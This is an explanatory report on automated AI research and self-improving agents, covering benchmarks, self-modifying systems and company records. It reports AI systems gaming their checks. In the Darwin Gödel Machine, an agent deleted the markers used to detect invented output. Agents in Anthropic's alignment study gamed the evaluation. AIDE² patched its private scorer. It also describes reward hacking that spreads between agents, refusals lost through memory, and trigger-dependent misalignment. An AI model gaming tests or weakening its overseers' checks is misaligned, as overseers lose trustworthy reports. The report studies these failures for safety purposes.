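| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 50.3% | Matching the official versions |
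| RSI Index | 41.7% | 57.9% | Top marks on the whole bundle |

The individual test results are more informative than the index. An index of 57.9% doesn't mean that AI can do 57.9% of the research. The index also isn't a plain average of the four scores above, which would be 47.3% for Sol and 30.2% for GPT-5.5, so it must include other tests or weight the scores unequally. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, has a slightly higher index than GPT-5.5 despite scoring lower on three of those four tests.

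The NanoGPT score is the share of the original training time that a model removes. If training originally took 100 minutes, Sol's version would take about 90 and the best human version, which scores 72.38%, would take about 28. The human record may reflect far more work than an agent can do in one trial, but it shows how much improvement was available.

Results on PostTrainBench Lite suggest quick progress. On the four benchmarks it keeps from the full version, Opus 4.6 had closed about 38% of the gap in ten hours, and Sol closed 50.3% in five. The comparison is rough because the Lite version drops one base model and caps each score. OpenAI says its models often fall back on a narrow set of strategies and don't yet reliably carry out a full post-training plan.

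GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05% on research debugging, or 32 of the 41 bugs. That is still below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability, the tier under "Critical". Astra also beat Sol at NanoGPT, although OpenAI cautions that tuning a small training run doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and operate a very large one. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* don't include an RSI Index, so the published index can't be extended to Astra.

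All of these are the company's own tests, and the debugging and kernel tasks use private material. Keeping the material private makes it less likely that a model was trained on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

### Whole research projects

The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, carries out a whole research project, from proposing an idea and searching the literature to running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. The version described in *Nature* in March 2026 wrote three papers that its developers submitted to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. However, people chose which papers to submit, and the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. Approval from peer reviewers, who judge whether a paper looks sound and interesting, is also weaker evidence than other researchers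 using the result. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation that found that no system could complete the full cycle from reading the literature to producing validated results.

Anthropic chose a research problem on which progress can be measured with a number. Alignment researchers expect to have to supervise systems more capable than they are. They study a stand-in for this situation by training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, many of which are wrong. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents proposed ideas and ran experiments in separate sandboxes, sharing their findings and code.

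The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. Suppose the weak model gets 60% on a task, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model gets 70% after learning from the weak model, it has recovered half the gap. Human researchers had recovered 23%, according to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026). Anthropic reports that the agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

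The 97% figure is for the chat data the agents used to develop their methods. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on programming. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its regular training system, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. The agents also found four ways to game the evaluation. In one, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. This raises the score but doesn't show how to supervise a more capable system.

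In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, the agents had to find training methods and data that improved a small open model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general ability.

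The agents succeeded on all ten. Anthropic reports that their best methods also worked on benchmarks the researchers had withheld and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is a stronger result than a high score on the original tests. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20%. But this compares the agents' best ideas, refined by repeated testing, with the average human idea, so it doesn't show what a human team would achieve with as many attempts.

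Even the larger models were small by current standards. An agent that can reduce sycophancy when it has a benchmark may be unable to notice a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

### Judging which research is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement separately from execution. It showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and recorded how often a model chose the one that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and the benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs about which they felt strongly. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. A model that guesses at random on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from random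 guessing.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed, so a model could disagree with them and be right. The experts seem to have spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, so their preferences are closer to first impressions than to the result of long study.

*TastyBench*, an earlier test, avoided expert opinion by asking models to predict which papers would gather citations fastest. Leading models did badly at this as well, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research. Nobody has yet built a large test that scores proposals by what happened when someone carried them out. Such a test would be slow and expensive, because it takes so long to find out whether a research decision was right.

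### Whether the work is useful to other people

A model can pass a test without saving anyone time. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

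The developers used early-2025 tools on code they already understood, where AI was probably least useful. In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both confidence intervals include no effect. The true gain is probably larger because the trial missed some of the tasks on which AI helps most. Many developers held these back because they didn't want to do them without AI.

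These trials concern software maintenance, but the developers' mistaken impressions matter for AI research too. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the software loop has about 60% of the strength it would need to sustain itself, a figure that depends on engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up. If engineers at AI companies misjudge this as badly as the developers did in 2025, the loop could be much weaker than estimated. Companies' records of which tasks their agents complete avoid this error but have others.

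METR also examined whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to use. In March 2026 it reported how maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified judged AI-written changes that had passed the tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, they would have rejected about half of these changes, for reasons such as poor code quality and ignoring the project's conventions.

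The changes came from agents released no later than 2025, and each agent submitted its work only once. A human developer would normally read the maintainer's objections and try again, and an agent might well fix many of the same faults if it could do so too. The finding therefore doesn't establish a lasting limit on what agents can do, though it does show that the automatic tests checked only part of what maintainers need.

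### Why a clear score can overstate research ability

People have already done much of the research before an agent starts on a clearly scored task. They have chosen the question, decided what would count as success and built a quick way to measure it. In the data filter example, the researcher did all this and also caught the scoring error. The agent mostly has to search for a higher score, and it can try many variations using little time or computing power. That advantage shrinks when a single attempt takes three months on a company's largest computers.

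A score can also rise because people adapt their agents to the test. By November 2026, several teams had built scaffolds for automated post-training, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares some of them with general-purpose agents on PostTrainBench. One scaffold, AutoTrainess, has human training expertise built into its tools, so part of its score reflects what its designers knew. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates many similar tasks from which a model can learn post-training. PostTrainBench alone can't show whether a model that practises this way becomes a better researcher or only becomes better at tasks that come with a base model, a target and a scoring program.

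The problem is more serious for safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Researchers have to combine many separate findings to estimate the risk from the next generation of models. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Benchmarks that test each study separately wouldn't reveal this error, because it arises when people combine the studies.

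The tests also understate ability in some ways. Ten hours on one chip is very little computing time by a company's standards. Many PostTrainBench agents stopped well before their time ran out, which a better scaffold could correct. And agents have solved nearly every task in METR's collection, so it can no longer be used to measure how much more they can do.

Much of AI research also has clear measures of success, and a self-sustaining loop of software improvement might need little more than a steady supply of better algorithms. Agents could therefore speed up capability research considerably while still judging safety proposals poorly.

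A more direct test would assign whole research projects at random to teams with and without agents, then compare the results a year later. METR's follow-up trial suggests that few researchers would agree to work without agents. The agents would also be several versions out of date by the time the results came in.

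## Experiments on systems that change themselves

In RE-Bench and PostTrainBench, the agent stays the same across all tasks. Other researchers let an agent rewrite itself, test the new version, and continue from there. These experiments can show whether one improvement makes the next easier to find, and whether an agent that behaves safely at the start still does so several versions later.

### What the loop can edit

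Almost all of these systems run the same loop. The system proposes a change, runs the changed version, scores it, keeps or rejects it, and repeats with whatever it kept. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* formalizes this loop without assuming that an accepted change improves ability or safety, since acceptance guarantees only a good score.

The systems differ in what they may edit. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) rewrites its own code to become cheaper, faster and better at programming tasks. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², whose published results are more detailed, it changes its scaffold but not its model's weights. ReSI, a system for making models harder to misuse, changes the weights through further training. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that can change a network's data, objective, architecture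 or weight-update rule while the network is still training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) studies direct edits to the weights, including repairs to a damaged copy of the model.

Most agents tested on the benchmark AI4AI-Bench still do not change the core learning algorithm, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to AI self-improvement.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

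Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a benchmark score. The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more tasks and enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

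After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks used to test it, up from 20%. It had gained tools for viewing and replacing particular lines instead of whole files. It had also started making several attempts at each task and using another model to choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also tested the evolved agents with other models and on the benchmark those agents had not evolved on.

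| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Full Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gain was even larger when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, replaced the original, so the evolved scaffold did more than compensate for the original model's quirks. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven, with the agent evolved on Polyglot improving by only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

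Selection also inflates some of the scores. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the best agent improved from 14% to 38%, but on the full benchmark it reached only 30.7%. The highest score among dozens of agents probably reflects luck as well as ability, so researchers need fresh tasks to measure the real gain.

Zhang and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment in which the original agent did all the editing. Its gains soon tapered off, while the version in which evolved agents edited themselves continued to improve. The evolved agents therefore seem to have been better at building successors than the original agent was, which is what recursive self-improvement requires in the strict sense.

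This is evidence of recursion, but in a favourable setting. Both the task and the edits were coding, so progress on one helped with the other. The system couldn't change its underlying model or the rules for choosing parents, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model limits how much the system can improve.

### Getting round the check

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to reduce hallucination. Their agents sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool they had never run, such as a log of passed tests. The check for this relied on special markers in the agent's logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. This stopped the check from detecting invented output but didn't fix the underlying problem. Because the archive keeps every change to the code, the researchers could trace what had happened.

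In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) compares this incident with similar cases and concludes that hidden tests and private scores prevent cheating better than instructions do. That conclusion fits the incident, in which an explicit instruction failed.

The problem is much older than language models. In 1981, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could create and revise its own rules of thumb, and it scored each rule by how much that rule contributed to discoveries. Huxiu recounts that one rule gained a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

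Anthropic had agents work on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, and considered limiting how often they saw their scores to prevent cheating. A cap stopped the cheating only when it was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and found the same tricks.

Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports that its self-improving systems have produced changes that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment, and agents that found ways around their constraints. An expert interviewed by Der Spiegel said that an open-ended self-improvement loop may stop after the first round if the AI can't tell whether its own work is good.

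### AIDE² and the ignition test

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, tries to improve an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling-style puzzle. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. A rewrite becomes the new starting point only if it raises the average score on data that the research agent never sees. Every version gets the same dollar budget, so none can score higher simply by spending more.

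In an eight-day run, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further complete runs accepted fewer rewrites, two and four.

The final version matched or beat Weco's own agent on four benchmarks that weren't used in the selection. One of these, improving a physics-based weather forecasting model, was unlike any task in the run. Progress wasn't steady, though. The version from step 47 did better than the final version, from step 85, on weather forecasting and machine-learning engineering, but worse on the other two benchmarks.

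Part of the gain came from better use of the budget. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and included the full history of its work in each prompt. The final version kept several strategies in use, and every five steps it tried a different strategy for improving its best solution. It also replaced the full history with a short summary, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, which left money for more attempts.

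The comparison between eight days and two years is less dramatic than it sounds, because AIDE² began with much of what Weco's engineers had learned. Its outer loop used Weco's human-engineered agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, to write the changes, and the starting agent was a simplified version of an earlier Weco product.

#### Less cheating, and access to the scoring

Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking on a kind of task that the run had not included. The agents wrote fast code for AI chips, and the researchers checked whether the measured speed-up held when the code was used in a real training program. The starting agent cheated in 55% of 38 cases, the version from step 47 in 39%, and the final version in 32%. Weco's human-engineered agent cheated in 39%.

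This is a fall from 21 cases to 12, and the final version beats the human-engineered agent by only three cases. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco's July announcement gave rates of 63% and 34%, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures. Private scoring may explain the improvement, since cheating on the visible score doesn't help an agent survive if the hidden score stays the same. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites were responsible. One of the added safeguards, a penalty for suspiciously high scores, never changed which solution the agent chose.

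In another rewrite, the final version added a patch to stop a private scoring script from crashing on all its test cases whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch is still worrying, because it means that code written inside the loop could affect how the private scoring ran. A harmful patch could have used the same route, and a statistical guarantee requires that the system be unable to alter the evaluator. The repair may also have raised the agent's score without making it a better researcher.

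#### Whether the improved agent improves agents better

During the main run, the research agent improved, but the human-engineered agent that did all the rewriting stayed the same. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which they put the version of the research agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop. They compared it with the human-engineered agent in three 50-step runs each, all starting from the same research agent.

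The average final scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The evolved agent got near its final score after about 20 steps, while the human-engineered one took about 40. The evolved agent may improve faster, but the runs varied too much for three of each to show this reliably, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say more runs would be prohibitively expensive because every step of the outer loop requires many runs of the inner one.

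Noqta reports that Weco doesn't believe its current system is near an intelligence explosion. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that systems across the field can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that no study has shown reliable acceleration. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison of editors is one such setting. For progress to accelerate, later improvements would have to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ones, which is the condition that r measures in the growth models.

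### Why a present score is a poor guide to descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving its own code, but its results include exceptions. Twice along the path to the best agent, a new version scored below its parent but led to a version that beat all its predecessors. A system that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have discarded both of these lower-scoring versions.

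Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's current benchmark score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. Their system instead scores an agent by the performance of its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure, "clade-level metaproductivity", as a practical approximation of the original Gödel machine's ideal.

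Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its three descendants solve 27, 26 and 25. Agent B solves 24, but its descendants solve 33, 34 and 35. A has the higher individual score, 50% to 40%. Across the clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, A's rate is 45% and B's is 52.5%, so B is the better starting point for further changes.

The drawback is that nobody can measure a clade before it exists, so the system has to spend some of its budget on agents that look mediocre without knowing which of them will produce strong descendants. Capability thresholds have the same problem, because a developer who tests only what a version can do today may underestimate one that is unusually easy to improve.

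### Losing refusals without retraining

A self-improving agent can become less safe even if nobody attacks it and its weights never change. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They studied agents that improve by building up memories, tools and workflows, as well as agents that train themselves.

In one experiment, a coding agent kept memories of its earlier work on ordinary software problems and used them on new tasks. It refused 99.4% of 160 requests for malicious code before it had these memories and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in the remaining quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references restored some of the lost refusals, but not all.

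A likely explanation is that the memories were full of examples in which completing the task was the right thing to do. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* describes a related problem, in which an agent saves a strategy that worked but leaves out the conditions that made it safe. For instance, an agent might remember that it deleted a database to fix an error, but not that the database was a test copy. The survey also cites work linking unauthorised actions to false memories of having received permission.

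Shao and colleagues found a similar effect when a program optimised an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows. Refusals fell from 46.3% to 6.3%. The optimised workflow produced several answers and combined them, which is a reasonable way to improve coding. But suppose each of three drafts independently has a 46.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step uses any draft that complies. All three would then be refusals only about 10% of the time, even though the model is no more willing to write malware than before.

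These figures come from particular agents and one set of harmful requests, so other agents may change by different amounts. But the figures show that an assessment of the model alone, or of the agent with an empty memory, can be badly out of date after the agent has done only ordinary work.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original model gave almost no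 such answers.

The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for it for use in teaching a security class, so the code can't be the whole cause. One explanation is that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give users bad code, and applied it elsewhere.

When a system trains on records of its own work, a shortcut in one area may therefore affect its behaviour in others. If CodeBot, the imaginary assistant that keeps learning, is rewarded for hiding faults in its code, tests of the code might reveal those faults but miss a wider change in its answers about people or power. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular phrase. The model's broader misalignment then appeared only with that phrase, so tests without it would have missed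 the problem.

The experiment shows that assessors can't limit their tests to the skill an update was meant to change. It doesn't show how often routine updates produce broad misalignment, because its training data was consistently bad, whereas an ordinary training set might contain a few bad examples among many good ones.

### Traits hidden in model-written data

A developer might try to protect a successor model by filtering harmful content out of the training data that the old model writes for it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that this can fail. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60%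 of the time after it.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, or at least starting from nearly the same weights. Number sequences from one of OpenAI's models did not pass its preference on to Alibaba's Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also explain this condition mathematically. If the teacher is only a small adjustment away from the student's starting weights, a small enough training step towards any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher overall. The student moves towards the teacher's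 weights even when the training data has nothing to do with the trait. The argument doesn't apply when the two models start from different weights.

How much this matters for successors depends on how a company builds them. The condition is met when a company repeatedly post-trains the same base model on its own outputs, but generally not when it trains a new base model from scratch. Even then, the new model can still learn any bad behaviour that is visible in the data. Developers could reduce the risk by having a model with a different base write the data.

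*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* cautions that several descendants with the same fault may have inherited it from a common ancestor, or may each have learned it from the same flawed test. Developers need records of where the training data came from, and separate tests of the descendants, to tell which happened.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Seeing other agents' work can also change an agent's behaviour, without any training or saved memory. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

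Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, which suggests that the agents were doing more than learning which behaviour earned a reward. Seeing the method may be enough to make an agent consider it. The habit also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

An assessor who tested each agent separately would have correctly found a low rate of cheating, but the rate in a group depends on what agents can see of each other's work. Companies often want agents to share their work to avoid duplicated effort. Anthropic's agents for alignment research, for example, exchanged both findings and code. Developers could limit what agents share, or show a new agent only results that have passed an independent check. But since rejected cheats also spread, developers would have to hide them as well as mark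 them as wrong.

### A gate that stays fixed

Several of these failures involve a safety property that the loop did not measure. One response is to measure it at every round and block any version that falls short. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a component that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system but that the system can't modify.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) repeats safety training in rounds and applies a fixed test to each new version of the model. In each round, automated attacks look for requests that make the current model respond unsafely. A research agent turns the successful attacks into training data, tries several training methods on a small scale, and uses the most promising ones to train full versions. A version passes only if it resists attacks better than before, still follows instructions, and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests.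 The next round starts from the passing version with the largest safety gain. If none passes, the process stops.

The minimum standards for following instructions and answering harmless requests compare each new version with the original model, not the previous version. This prevents small losses from adding up. If each version could be 2% worse than the one before, the model could be about 18% worse after ten rounds and still have passed every time. Comparing with the original model limits the total loss to 2%, at least as far as the tests can measure.

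Zheng and colleagues applied ReSI to four models and then tested them with X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack method that the training had not used. The average share of successful attacks fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. Rates for individual models ranged from 17.0% to 43.4%, while the lowest rate among the frontier models they tested was 56.7%. The models largely kept their general abilities, with some variation between tasks.

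The models' resistance to an unfamiliar attack is the strongest part of this result, because it shows that they learned more than how to recognise the attacks in their training data. But nearly a third of the attacks still worked, and resistance to harmful requests is only one aspect of safety. ReSI might not detect a model that hides faults in its work or cheats after watching another agent do so.

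ReSI also tries to make a model safer without making it less capable, whereas companies mainly try to make models more capable without making them less safe. A gate that works in the first case may be harder to maintain in the second, because optimizing for capability tends to favor updates that reduce safety in ways the gate doesn't measure. In addition, ReSI changes only the target model. The research procedure and the tests stay the same, so Zheng and colleagues describe their loop as recursive only in a bounded sense.

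The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes how self-improvement can also stall when the evaluator never changes, and how researchers instead let evaluators evolve alongside the agents. The researchers call their result narrow and preliminary. If the approach works at larger scale, though, developers will have a reason to change the tests that let them compare one version with the next.

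A developer can partly avoid this conflict by changing the tests that find problems while keeping the standard for acceptance. ReSI allows this, since new kinds of attack can be added to the search for weaknesses without lowering the minimum standards at the gate. But if a fixed gate misses some kind of problem, it will keep missing it, and someone outside the loop has to decide when to correct the gate.

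### From a scaffold to a frontier model

AIDE² tested 99 rewrites in eight days, about one every two hours. If each candidate were a new frontier model that took three months to train, testing 99 of them one after another would take almost 25 years. Companies can try ideas on small models first, but they still have to test whether the ideas work at full size. The experiments are therefore most informative about loops with similarly quick feedback, such as rewriting a scaffold or repeatedly post-training one model, as Cursor does with Composer. They provide much less evidence about how quickly one base model could lead to a better one.

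Experiments on small systems are better at showing that a failure is possible than at showing how common it will be. A company that gives agents lasting memories, trains successors on model-written data, or lets agents read each other's work is using the same mechanisms that went wrong in these studies, but its models and safeguards might make the effects larger or smaller. Emergent misalignment was weaker in GPT-3.5 and in smaller open models than in GPT-4o, so tests on small models can understate a problem. Vaid's experiments avoid this limitation because they used frontier models, although the agents still worked on tasks designed for an experiment.

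The lack of harm in a sandbox is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour in their agents, but those agents worked only on getting better at coding benchmarks and had limited network access and strict time limits. An agent inside an AI company may be able to reach the training data, the tests and the computers that run them.

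## Records from inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI already run the loop on frontier models, and in 2026 both companies published figures about it. Some figures measure inputs, such as the time and money a company spends on running agents. Others measure activity, such as the code written and experiments run. Only a few measure results, meaning improvements in the models. In the data filter example, the agents' overnight computing bill is an input, the filter and the training runs are activity, and the only result is whatever the bigger model gains from the filter.

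Growth models require data on results, but companies publish more about inputs and activity because those are easier to count. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* lists lines of code and experiments as "outputs" alongside an index of model capability, but only the index measures whether the AI models improved.

### Agent time and spending

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, converts agents' running time into eight-hour workdays. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the staff's.

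The 3.1 agent-workdays come to about 25 hours, roughly what OpenAI would record if every member of staff kept one agent running 24 hours a day. This doesn't mean that agents do three times as much research as people, because an agent may finish in an hour what would take a person all day, or may spend that hour pursuing a mistake that a person would have spotted in a minute. The figure also leaves out some agent use, and OpenAI's "researchers" include people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

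Spending on agents has risen quickly. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. By the November report, the median was $2,400. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day. Spending this much shows that the company expects a large benefit, but not how large the benefit is.

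OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were producing more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share, which fits the division of labour described earlier, in which people choose the questions. But OpenAI measured the share in tokens, and a decision to abandon a project takes far fewer tokens than a program, so planning would look small even if agents did a lot of it.

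### Code and experiments

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

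In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. The timing strongly suggests that agents caused the increase. But Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code doesn't measure their quality.

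Staff estimates of the gain are lower. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have done regardless. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) advised caution about both this estimate and the roughly twofold estimate from its own research.

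OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 until one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, and researchers didn't obviously move to another channel staffed by people. These records of requests for help are less direct evidence, but they are useful because nobody was trying to improve them. They suggest that agents have removed a source of delay, although they don't show how much time researchers used to lose to it.

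### How much agents finish without help

An engineer can direct every step of a program that Claude writes, so the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how independently the AI works. Anthropic has separately reported that the share of research work done with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. "High-level supervision" suggests that a person sets the goal and reviews the outcome but doesn't guide the steps in between. The figure depends heavily on how the company defines that term and on the unit of work it counts. If agents mainly get the shorter tasks, 26% of tasks could be a much smaller share of the hours.

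OpenAI estimates that when researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% without help in March and 46% in October. The success rate varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Much of this difference may be because a monitoring agent often has a clear signal to watch, such as a crash, whereas serving code has to be both correct and fast on a large and complicated system.

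According to the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. Success rates that allow such help aren't comparable to the 46% figure, which excludes it. For example, if agents succeeded at 60 out of 100 tasks but needed help with 31 of those 60, their unaided success rate would be 29%.

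OpenAI said in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention figures are consistent with this claim because the definition allows for human direction, but they also show how far an intern is from the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028.

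In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended engineering problems at Anthropic, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

Anthropic also used its records to test models' research judgement. It found 129 points in real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

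These were moments when the human had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Together, the results suggest that a model could give a useful second opinion to a researcher who is stuck, but they don't support letting it make all the decisions, because it would also replace many good ones with worse ones.

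### Why more work is not proportionally more progress

A rising success rate can reflect a change in what people delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of their tasks, their overall success rate is 36%. If it grows to three-fifths, the overall rate rises to 57%, although the agents have not improved. The rate can also fall as researchers come to trust their agents more and give them harder problems. OpenAI reduces this problem by grouping tasks according to how long they would take a person, but two tasks that each take three hours can differ greatly in difficulty.

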